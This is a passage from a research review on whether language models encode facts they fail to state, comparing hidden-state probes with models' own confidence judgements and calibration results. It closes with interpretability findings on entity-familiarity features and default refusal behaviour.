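They found a larger difference in a second task, in which the 0.6B model read a list of moves on a grid and judged a proposed final position. A probe that saw only the proposed position scored exactly 0.5, so the wording alone didn't reveal the answer. With two or three moves, the probe on the full input had an AUROC of 0.704, and the margin had one of 0.587. With four to six moves, both were close to chance. The probe evidently doesn't find an unstated verdict in every task, and when it does, the output may contain much less information about that verdict.

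A bad prompt can also make the margins rank answers incorrectly. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, the ranking sometimes reversed in larger models. In one arrangement, the 4B model's AUROC fell to 0.03, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Gekhman and colleagues also asked for letters, but used the more natural "A" for correct. Their verdicts weren't reversed, since they beat the other external scores everywhere, but a prompt that asked for "yes" or "no" might have ranked the answers better and left a smaller gap between internal and external scores.

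Ties could also matter, because K counts each exact tie as a complete failure. A model that is nearly certain about several candidates may give them equal or almost equal scores, as Gemma did with Volvo Buses and BMW Group. Counting each tie as half a success would raise the K of Gemma's verdicts on that question from 5/8 to 5.5/8, still well below the probe's 8/8.

The objection therefore applies much more to the word "hidden" in general than to this measurement. But Villuri and colleagues did not rerun the factual questions. They studied synthetic logic tasks in which the prompt contained all the information the models needed, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' models had to recall it, so the very small gap Villuri and colleagues found at 8B is not a good estimate of the gap for facts.

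### What a probe can learn from the answer's wording

The hidden states given to a probe encode the wording of a candidate answer as well as anything the model knows about it. If right and wrong answers tend to be worded differently, the probe can learn to tell them apart by wording, without using what the model knows.

Villuri and colleagues demonstrated this by having models write the conclusions themselves, then predicting whether each conclusion was correct from ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete. When two strong language models strictly graded the 4B model's answers, these features had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to the features did not improve the predictions. The models' wrong answers were mostly fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the form of an answer often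 showed that it was wrong.

The results also depended on how answers were graded. When Villuri and colleagues marked an answer correct if it contained the right keywords, the probes seemed to do well even on new logical structures. Keywords are part of the wording, so a probe can predict these grades without detecting whether the conclusion is right. Careful grading cut the share of answers marked correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked.

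Some other apparent successes come from differences between questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found that probes on another model's hidden states usually predicted a model's success about as well as probes on its own. K avoids this problem because it only compares answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty can't be mistaken for differences in correctness.

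Comparing answers to the same question does not remove clues in their wording, though. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a 2.6-billion-parameter model early in its reasoning about logic puzzles, before it stated an answer. Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. But a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read only the visible text did about as well.

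### Could wording explain the gap in K?

Gekhman and colleagues' probe may have benefited in this way. In its training data, the correct answers were greedy answers that exactly matched the dataset. The wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common and can produce odd phrasing. The probe could have learned to score tidy names higher. The true answers that the researchers added by hand were always tidy, so they would have an advantage over messy candidates.

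This is unlikely to explain the whole result. To rank the true answer first, the probe had to score it above every wrong candidate, and many of those were presumably tidy names too. All the correct examples in the training data were greedy answers, so the probe should also have learned to give higher scores to answers the model was likely to generate. That would lower the score of an answer that never appeared in 1,000 attempts.

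A control that hides the question from the probe would help to settle this. Villuri and colleagues ran an equivalent control in their logic task by removing the premises. The AUROC was still 0.817, compared with 0.962 on the full input, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded by itself. When the invalid conclusions used the same words with their roles swapped, removing the premises reduced the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592. Gekhman and colleagues did not report such a control for their factual questions. Wording probably matters less there, because names offer fewer clues than whole sentences, but nobody has measured its effect.

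The probe also had the advantage of training on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the external scores used no training. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) illustrates how much this can matter, in a task about how diagnostic evidence bears on causal questions. Taking a Qwen2.5 model's highest-scoring option gave a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the types of answer) of 0.434. A classifier trained on the scores of the four options reached 0.545, and one trained on the hidden states reached 0.659. Training on the scores therefore closed about half of the gap between the untrained method and the hidden-state classifier. It closed much less of the gap on a stricter count of complete pairs of questions, where the three methods recovered 4, 8 and 21 of 49 pairs. A similar classifier trained on the three external scores would be a fairer comparison for Gekhman and colleagues'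 probe.

Grading errors could affect the 9% figure. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its grades by hand. None of the 540 rejected answers they checked was correct. But each question had more than 200 rejected answers, so even an error rate of 0.3%, which this check could easily miss, would affect many questions. Some correct answers counted as never generated might then have appeared in another form. The true error rate is probably lower, because most rejected answers name a different person.

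### Knowledge and prediction in multiple-choice questions

Another way to look for unused knowledge is to train two probes on the same hidden state. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) trains a knowledge probe to predict the correct option and a prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose. If the model used everything the knowledge probe can read, the two probes should usually agree.

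The table shows how often each model chose correctly, and how many percentage points higher or lower the knowledge probe scored.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (bias about age) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
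| MMLU Humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| MMLU STEM | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | +0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

The gap is large on tests of misconceptions and bias but close to zero on most tests of knowledge. Even the large gaps may not entirely reflect knowledge, because the probe learned from each benchmark's own answer key. The right answer to about half of the BBQ questions is that the text doesn't say. Llama chose this option in only 13 to 27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38 to 51%. A probe could learn from the key that this option is often right, without detecting anything about a particular question.

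Park and colleagues also found that the two probes read different directions in the hidden state. They then shifted the hidden state just enough for the prediction probe's scores to match the knowledge probe's. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%, so the information the knowledge probe reads can affect the answer. When Qwen had to answer without options, its accuracy rose only from 41.7% to 44.2%. Directions learned on one benchmark often failed on another, though some transferred between similar tasks.

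The gaps on knowledge tests are small compared with the 40% gap in K. One likely reason is that the facts differ in difficulty. Gekhman and colleagues' models answered only about 21% of their questions correctly with greedy decoding, whereas Park and colleagues' models answered 55 to 91% of the knowledge questions correctly. Calderon and colleagues found that large models have particular trouble recalling rare facts, so the knowledge that models fail to use may mostly concern such facts. The models in the multiple-choice tests also saw all the options together, and they may use what they know more easily that way than when judging one candidate at a time.

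*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported that a hidden-state score beat the probability of each option's text by up to 32 points on science and general-knowledge questions, in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. That probability is a weak baseline, since Gekhman and colleagues consistently got better rankings from a model's verdicts. The score also did not improve the choice among answers the model had generated itself. The paper has also appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so these gains are best treated as unsettled.

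### Larger models

Nobody appears to have recalculated K for a model with more than 9 billion parameters. The method is laborious because researchers must generate 1,000 answers per question, then grade them and score them in several ways. It also requires access to hidden states, which companies rarely give outsiders for their strongest models. In their later study of thinking, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 32B about the same four relations, but they compared answers with and without thinking, not probes with outputs.

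The closest work on larger models is *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, which made it possible to count how often each entity appeared in that data. On multiple-choice questions about entities that appeared exactly once, the 7B model was right 53.6% of the time and the 32B model 68.2%. A probe scored 84.3% on both models. *LUMOS* concludes that the models encode rare facts they fail to express, and that this gap narrows as models get larger.

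The size of that gap is hard to interpret because, as Ye and colleagues warn, the probe's score and the model's accuracy are not directly comparable. The probe's score measures how well hidden states separate correct from incorrect cases, while accuracy measures how often the model picks the right option. For common entities, the 32B model was right 92.2% of the time while the probe scored only 72.3%, so subtracting one from the other would imply that the model expresses more than it knows.

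Comparing one accuracy figure with another is safer. Giving the models five worked examples raised the 7B model's accuracy on the rare entities to 63.3% but made almost no difference to the 32B model's. So part of the 7B model's problem was how it answered, as with the 0.6B model that always answered "YES".

Park and colleagues' results also suggest that the gap narrows in larger models but doesn't disappear. On TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe beat Qwen3 4B by 22 points and Qwen3 14B by 14. Calderon and colleagues found that larger Gemma models had more encoded facts that they could not recall without thinking. Both findings could hold if a larger model becomes better at judging a supplied answer but still fails to produce many answers by itself. Its verdicts would then come close to the probe in K, while its probability of generating the right answer would lag behind.

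## What calibration studies show about models' judgements of their own knowledge

Most of the signals discussed so far are hard to use without the correct answer or access to a model's hidden states. Asking a model whether it knows an answer requires neither, so its reply would be a convenient signal if it were reliable. Researchers have tested such replies since at least 2022, but nearly always by checking whether the model answers the question correctly. In Hart's test, by contrast, people predicted whether they would recognise an answer they had just failed to recall.

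### Confidence in an answer and confidence in knowing

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured two probabilities in models with up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when labelling one of its own answers true or false, much like the verdicts Gekhman and colleagues collected. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, and it requires no proposed answer.

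Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing a model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, at least for short answers. Models of every size judged answers written by smaller models better than their own. That makes sense, because a model's own mistakes are answers that it finds plausible.

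P(IK) is closer to a feeling of knowing because the model has no answer to judge. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added a small output to the model for this score and trained the whole network to predict the labels. The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model's scores separated questions it usually answered correctly from the rest, measured by AUROC.

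| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ability transferred to new subjects, but unevenly, and calibration transferred less well. On story completion, the model trained only on trivia gave nearly every question a low score.

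P(IK) predicts whether a model will answer correctly, which is not quite the same as whether it knows the answer. Owain Evans pointed out to Kadavath and colleagues that a model asked to name a composite number up to 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random. For partial access, the more important case is a model that knows a fact but fails to produce it. If all 30 of its answers are wrong, they receive 30 "I don't know" labels, just as they would if the model had never learned the fact. An ideal P(IK) would therefore be close to zero even for questions where Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked the true answer first but the model never generated it.

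### Stated confidence in recent models

Most users can learn a model's confidence only by asking for it. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews studies that compare the confidence models state with confidence calculated from their token probabilities. The calculated confidence consistently separated right from wrong answers better, so a model's statements leave out some of the information in its token probabilities. The review also reports that when people and models did the same tasks, both tended to be overconfident, and their confidence could be about equally good at separating right from wrong answers.

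In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Using separate conversations stops a model from simply defending an answer it has just given. The two middle columns of the table are calculated from the paper's published percentages.

| Model | Answered correctly | Said "yes" when its answer was right | Said "yes" when its answer was wrong | Right after saying "no" | d′ |
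|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 95% | 77% | 54% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 97% | 88% | 77% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 84% | 53% | 82% | 0.95 |

The last column is a measure of discrimination from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of "yes" when right) − z(share of "yes" when wrong)

Here z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For Claude, d′ is 1.01 − 0.06 = 0.95. A model whose replies contained no information would score zero. If confidence followed normal curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, a d′ of 0.95 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.75.

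The models look much better when judged by simple agreement. Gemini's replies matched its performance 90.7% of the time, the best of the three, but it would have reached 92.7% by always saying "yes". The other two models would also have scored higher by always saying "yes".

Claude said "no", it didn't know the answer, to about 18% of the questions, and then answered 82% of those correctly. A "no" from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that it can't answer, and even weaker evidence that it doesn't hold the fact. A "yes" was informative but not reliable, since every model also said "yes" to more than half of the questions it got wrong. The models may have held some of those facts but failed to recall them, though the study did not test this.

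In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate their confidence after each answer, along with six other things, including how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it. All ratings were from 1 to 10. The models were overconfident, and their ratings of effort or ability often predicted failure better than their confidence did. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average of 7 to 10 points, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Part of this gain comes from choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. On tasks that mainly required recall, ability and confidence were the most informative. So the choice of question affects how informative a model's self-report is, and a poor result from one question doesn't show that the model has no better information.

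### Declining to answer

A model can also show what it thinks it knows by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark of difficult factual questions whose main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model loses points for a wrong guess but not for declining. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the benchmark, reported in November that even the best models scored barely above zero, so they were right only slightly more often than they were wrong.

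Models have improved a lot since then. Earlier in 2026, the Artificial Analysis rankings listed GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a score of 20. They later listed Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 67% and a score of 43. Claude Fable 5.2 now ranks first on both measures, with an accuracy of 79% and a score of 67. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction. Most answers that were neither right nor wrong are presumably cases where the model declined to answer.

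| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Share of failures that were not wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | about 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 43% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than its predecessor and declines to answer more often when it would be wrong. It still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly.

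How often a model declines to answer depends on its policy as well as its self-knowledge. This benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. For a while the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, and it could reach 1% by declining almost every question. Two models with equally good self-knowledge can also decline at very different rates if their developers penalised wrong answers differently.

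The benchmark cannot distinguish partial access to an answer from ignorance, because a model that declines a question gets the same score whether it never learned the answer or would have recognised it immediately. Declining more of the questions it would get wrong makes a model more reliable, but the score does not show how often the model had some knowledge of the answer when it declined.

### What models learn when they train to predict their own accuracy

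Stated confidence can be a much worse predictor of accuracy on harder questions and in smaller models. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten small open models to estimate their chance of answering multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic correctly before they answered them. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was only 0.04. The researchers then trained each model, together with a probe on its final hidden state, to predict the original model's accuracy. On new topics from the same datasets, these predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

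This comparison overstates how much the models' statements improved, because the first figure comes from a number that the model wrote and the second from the probe. The more interesting result is what the probe learned to track. Yax and colleagues compared its predictions with two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency is how strongly it favours any one option:

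consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is about 0.88 regardless of which option is right. But its accuracy is 0.97 if the most probable option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

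On medical topics outside the training set, the predictions for Qwen3.5 9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was very confident about many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions, whereas the medical ones came from different specialties. Across all the datasets, predictions were closer to accuracy for questions that resembled the training data and closer to consistency for those that did not.

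The models therefore seem to have learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, which helped only with similar questions. They also seem to have learned to track how consistently they would give the same answer, which helped with every kind of question and appeared earlier in training. Tracking consistency usually helps because a competent model is mostly consistent when it is right, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

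Consistency is also a poor guide to unsaid knowledge. On the Volvo question, a consistency measure would show Gemma as fairly confident in the wrong answer. If a model instead gives many different names, its consistency is low whether it failed to retrieve a stored fact or never learned it. In both cases, consistency describes the answers the model is considering, which may not include the missing one.

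The models in this study also saw the options while they predicted their accuracy. People in Hart's experiments had to predict whether they would recognize the answer before they saw any options, which is harder because they could not check whether one looked right.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues trained the models' yes-or-no statements about whether they knew an answer, instead of training a probe. They repeatedly made slightly altered copies of a model, scored each copy and moved the model towards the copies that scored best. For each question, a copy earned one point for a right answer and one point if its "yes" or "no" matched whether the answer was right. Without the point for right answers, a model could have scored perfectly by answering everything wrongly and always saying "no".

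This raised d′ for Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above that of the three much larger commercial models. So a model that makes poor statements about itself may still have the information to make better ones. But like the labels for P(IK), these rewards train a model to say "no" whenever it fails to recall an answer, even if it would recognise the answer at once.

### New facts and outdated judgements

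A judgement that detected stored facts directly should keep up when a model learns new ones. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested this. They asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and calculated a score from the two possible replies:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They then trained seven models on new trivia answers and measured how well the score separated right from wrong answers to other trivia questions before and after the training.

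| Model | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy (points) | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% | +2 | 0.519 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | +6 | 0.529 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% | +12 | 0.739 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | +7 | 0.724 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% | +6 | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | +4 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | +2 | 0.672 | 0.634 |

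Every model became more accurate, but AUROC fell in six of the seven. Only the 3B model lost most of its ability to judge itself, though the two smallest had almost none to begin with. The other falls were between 0.026 and 0.042. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error of a single AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.016, so some of these falls could be noise. If AUROC were equally likely to rise or fall for each model, it would fall in at least six of the seven about 6% of the time.

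A further experiment on Qwen2.5 7B is more convincing. Longer training on 5,000 trivia questions reduced the AUROC of the model's self-judgement on other questions from 0.688 to 0.519, and the model then judged that it could answer practically everything. The training also cut its accuracy on those questions from 67% to 55%, so the damage was not limited to self-judgement. Fu and colleagues therefore tried a gentler method, which corrected only the wrong part of the model's own answers. Accuracy on other questions held steady at 68%, but the AUROC of its self-judgement still fell to 0.603.

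Training the judgement separately on several stages of the update brought AUROC back up to 0.770, and a final round of reinforcement learning raised it to 0.809. When the model was given two more sets of facts and its judgement was not retrained, AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754. Retraining the judgement each time kept AUROC near 0.80. Anyone who relies on a model's self-assessment should therefore test it again after each update.

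Fu and colleagues also tried to locate the yes-or-no judgement inside the network. They corrupted a model's representation of a question's subject, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time to see which layers brought the judgement back. Restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the Qwen2.5 models had the strongest effect. Earlier research had located stored facts about one-third of the way through, and Fu and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the judgement is about the model's knowledge rather than part of recall itself.

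The signal's late position is weak evidence for that view, though the view may be right. A model has to turn its judgement into the word "yes" or "no", and in Rana's experiments the answers to ordinary factual questions also formed fairly late. The late signal also appeared whether the judgement was right or wrong, so finding it in a particular layer doesn't show that it detects knowledge.

### Predicting recall and predicting recognition

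Before any training, Qwen2.5 7B judged that it could answer 68% of the trivia questions it got wrong. Fu and colleagues call these judgements illusions. By Hart's standard, a person who is sure of knowing a name, says the wrong one and then picks the right one from a list had a correct feeling of knowing, so some of the model's judgements may also have been correct.

Nearly all studies of model confidence pool every question and test whether the model's judgement predicts a correct answer. A model can do well on this test even if its judgements contain no information about what it still knows when it fails to answer. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Each recalls 60 answers and would recognise 20 of the other 40 in a list.

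| Outcome | Questions | Model A says "I know" | Model B says "I know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Not recalled, but recognised | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Neither recalled nor recognised | 20 | 10 | 2 |

AUROC measures how well model A's judgement predicts recall. Pairing each recalled answer with each failure gives 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. Model A says "I know" only for the recalled answer in 54 × 20 = 1,080 pairs. It gives the same reply for both in 54 × 20 + 6 × 20 = 1,200 pairs, each of which counts as half. Its AUROC is therefore (1,080 + 600) / 2,400, or 0.70. Model B also says "I know" for 54 recalled answers and 20 failures, so it has the same AUROC.

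The two models differ on the 40 failures, which form 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of a recognised and an unrecognised answer. Model A replies "I know" only for the recognised answer in 10 × 10 = 100 pairs and gives the same reply to both answers in 200. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (100 + 100) / 400 = 0.50, which is chance level. Model B's AUROC is (324 + 36) / 400 = 0.90. A standard calibration study would rate the two models equally, although only model B shows a feeling of knowing.

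Switching to a recognition test doesn't solve the problem if researchers still pool all the questions. If model A also recognises every answer it recalls, it recognises 80 answers. It says "I know" for 64 of those and for 10 of the 20 it doesn't recognise, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. The whole effect comes from the questions whose answers it can recall, because its judgement is useless on the rest.

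Training a model to predict its recall better could even make it worse at signalling knowledge it cannot articulate. A model that predicted its own recall perfectly would output "I know" for all 60 recalled answers and for none of the 40 failures. Its AUROC for recall would be 1, but its replies to the failed questions would be identical, so they could not show which answers it would recognise. A graded score might keep some of this information. A model that is right in five of 30 attempts should get a higher P(IK) than one that is never right, and it is probably more likely to recognise the answer. But none of these studies report how well their scores perform on failed questions alone.

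### Judgements about questions a model has failed

No published study appears to run Hart's full procedure on a language model. In its discussion of memory, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) covers only judgements of learning, which are predictions of how well one will remember something later. The GPT models in the studies it covers were largely bad at these predictions, though Liu, Gani and colleagues caution that newer models may differ.

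Two studies of recall failure are related, but neither asked models to predict whether they would recognise an answer they could not recall. Calderon and colleagues liken their multiple-choice results to the feeling of knowing, because models recognised answers that they could not recall. *Before the Word* (2026) looks at small models that fail to produce a name from a description but succeed at a related selection task, and it states that it does not measure a feeling of knowing.

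Sok and colleagues provide the closest evidence about questions that models fail. Supplying the correct first token of the answer corrected about two-thirds of errors when that token was the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third when it ranked below the top thousand. A model's output probabilities therefore contain information about which errors a hint can fix. However, finding the token's rank requires knowing the right answer, and the researchers did not ask the models to predict whether a hint would help.

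Models can sometimes act on how much they know without being asked about it. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on diaries of one to eight entries, each written by a different invented person, and then asked for all of one person's entries. Smaller models often produced a random number of entries, but models that were large enough and had enough training data usually produced the right number. This self-knowledge concerns entries that the model can produce, and the experiment did not test whether a model that left out an entry could tell that one was missing.

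WikiProfile already provides most of what a proper test needs, because it checks recall, recognition and encoding for the same facts. Researchers would only have to add a question after each failure, such as "Would you recognise the correct answer among four options?" With thinking off, GPT-5 alone would produce about 830 failures, roughly 100 of them on facts it had not encoded. That is enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.6 from chance, at least for separating encoded from unencoded facts.

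The main difficulty is that models rarely leave a question blank. As with people, confidence in a wrong answer could then be mistaken for a feeling of knowing, and telling the model that it was wrong would give it a hint. Asking in a new conversation avoids both problems, but the model then has no record of having failed, so the question must be whether it would recognise the answer, not just whether it knows it. In the recognition test, a model may choose its wrong answer again if that is one of the options, but leaving it out may lead the model to the right answer just because the one it prefers is missing.

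## Where a model's sense of knowing comes from

Suppose a model gives the wrong birthplace for Barack Obama but, when asked, says it knows where he was born. It might say so because it holds some trace of the right answer, Honolulu. It might be responding only to Obama's name, which appears often in its training data, in which case it would be just as confident that it knew his shoe size. Or it might have learned that questions about presidents are usually easy, which another model could judge equally well. Only a trace of Honolulu would give the model access to the missing answer. Familiarity with the name or the easiness of the question could still make such replies correct on average, much as familiar terms in a question can make people's feelings of knowing accurate.

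### Features that respond to known names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for a signal that the model knows a name. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

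To find the signal, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands. Each direction, or feature, is active in some contexts and inactive in most, and many features correspond to something a person can recognise. Ferrando and colleagues gave every feature a score based on its activity at the last token of the name:

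separation score = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85 for players, the difference between the two rates. If it scores only 0.30 for songs, it probably has more to do with basketball than with knowing. The researchers therefore ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They also discarded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

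The best features worked for all four kinds of name and lay in the middle layers. In the 2B model, the unknown-name feature is active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine", and the known-name feature is active on the real versions. The researchers also tested 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name features were more active on these titles and the known-name features were less active.

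They then tested whether the features affect what a model does, by steering it. Steering adds a feature's direction to the hidden states while the model is running:

new hidden state = hidden state + α × direction

Adding the unknown-name direction made the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Altering the model's weights so that no part of it could write the unknown-name direction reduced refusals sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added direction was about twice as long as the hidden state, which makes this a very strong intervention.

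Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the models without assistant training, and the same features controlled refusals in the assistant versions. Assistant training therefore seems to have used a distinction the models had already learned.

The features also affect recall. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them fetch facts from the tokens of a name. Adding the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew it. This could matter for unsaid knowledge, though nobody appears to have tested it. If a model has encoded a few facts about an obscure person but treats the name as unknown, it may fetch less from the name and also be more likely to say it doesn't know the answer. The same feature would then cause the recall failure and suppress the signal that the fact is there.

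Steering had a smaller effect on the models' statements about their own knowledge. The researchers asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." The 2B model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the known-name direction slightly strengthened this tendency, and steering with the unknown-name direction weakened it for known names. A model's statement that it knows something can therefore depend partly on whether it recognises the name.

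The features make a fairly coarse distinction, because a name counted as known once the model got two facts right. A model could have learned a player's team and birthplace but not his height, and the known-name feature would be active for questions about all three. The labels are also doubtful for the names that matter most here. As Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, a name would count as unknown if the model had encoded the facts about the person but failed to recall them.

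### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and traced how these features strengthened or weakened one another. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model's reply was an apology that it could find no record of him.

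According to the trace, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks the assistant something, which inclines the model toward refusing. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress it, and the model answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

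The account is probably incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, although the trace suggests it might. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases are drawn from those successes.

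Later work supports the link between familiarity and refusal in another model. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied 12 models, and only Gemma 4 12B declined questions without any intervention. Shifting that model's hidden states along a single familiarity direction in one layer raised its refusal rate on questions about well-known subjects from 24% to 100%. Shifting them the opposite way lowered the rate for unknown subjects from 73% to zero.

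*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar arrangement behind Gemma 3 27B's reports of inserted thoughts. One set of features promoted the answer "no" by default, and inserting a thought activated other features that suppressed the first set. Removing the model's general tendency to refuse raised its detection rate about sixfold, to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate to 7.3%. So training can make a model deny something it has the information to report. Some "I don't know" replies could likewise reflect a cautious default more than a lack of knowledge.

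Features that mark wrong answers are harder to find. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* searched 32,768 features in a small model and found one that produces the opening word of a refusal. It found no comparable feature for wrong answers, and the features most associated with them reflected the topic or phrasing. Ferrando and colleagues had slightly more success in the first-generation Gemma 2B. One feature active in texts about undisclosed information, such as the unknown cause of a fire, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

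### A familiar name without the fact

A familiar name may suppress refusal even when the model can't answer the question. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, the model declined to answer.

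Several of the known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan question were weakly active for the Karpathy question. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made Claude refuse. This supports the view that Claude answered because it recognised the name. The result does not show that Claude lacked the fact, since Lindsey and colleagues do not report checking whether Claude would have recognised a paper that Karpathy did write.

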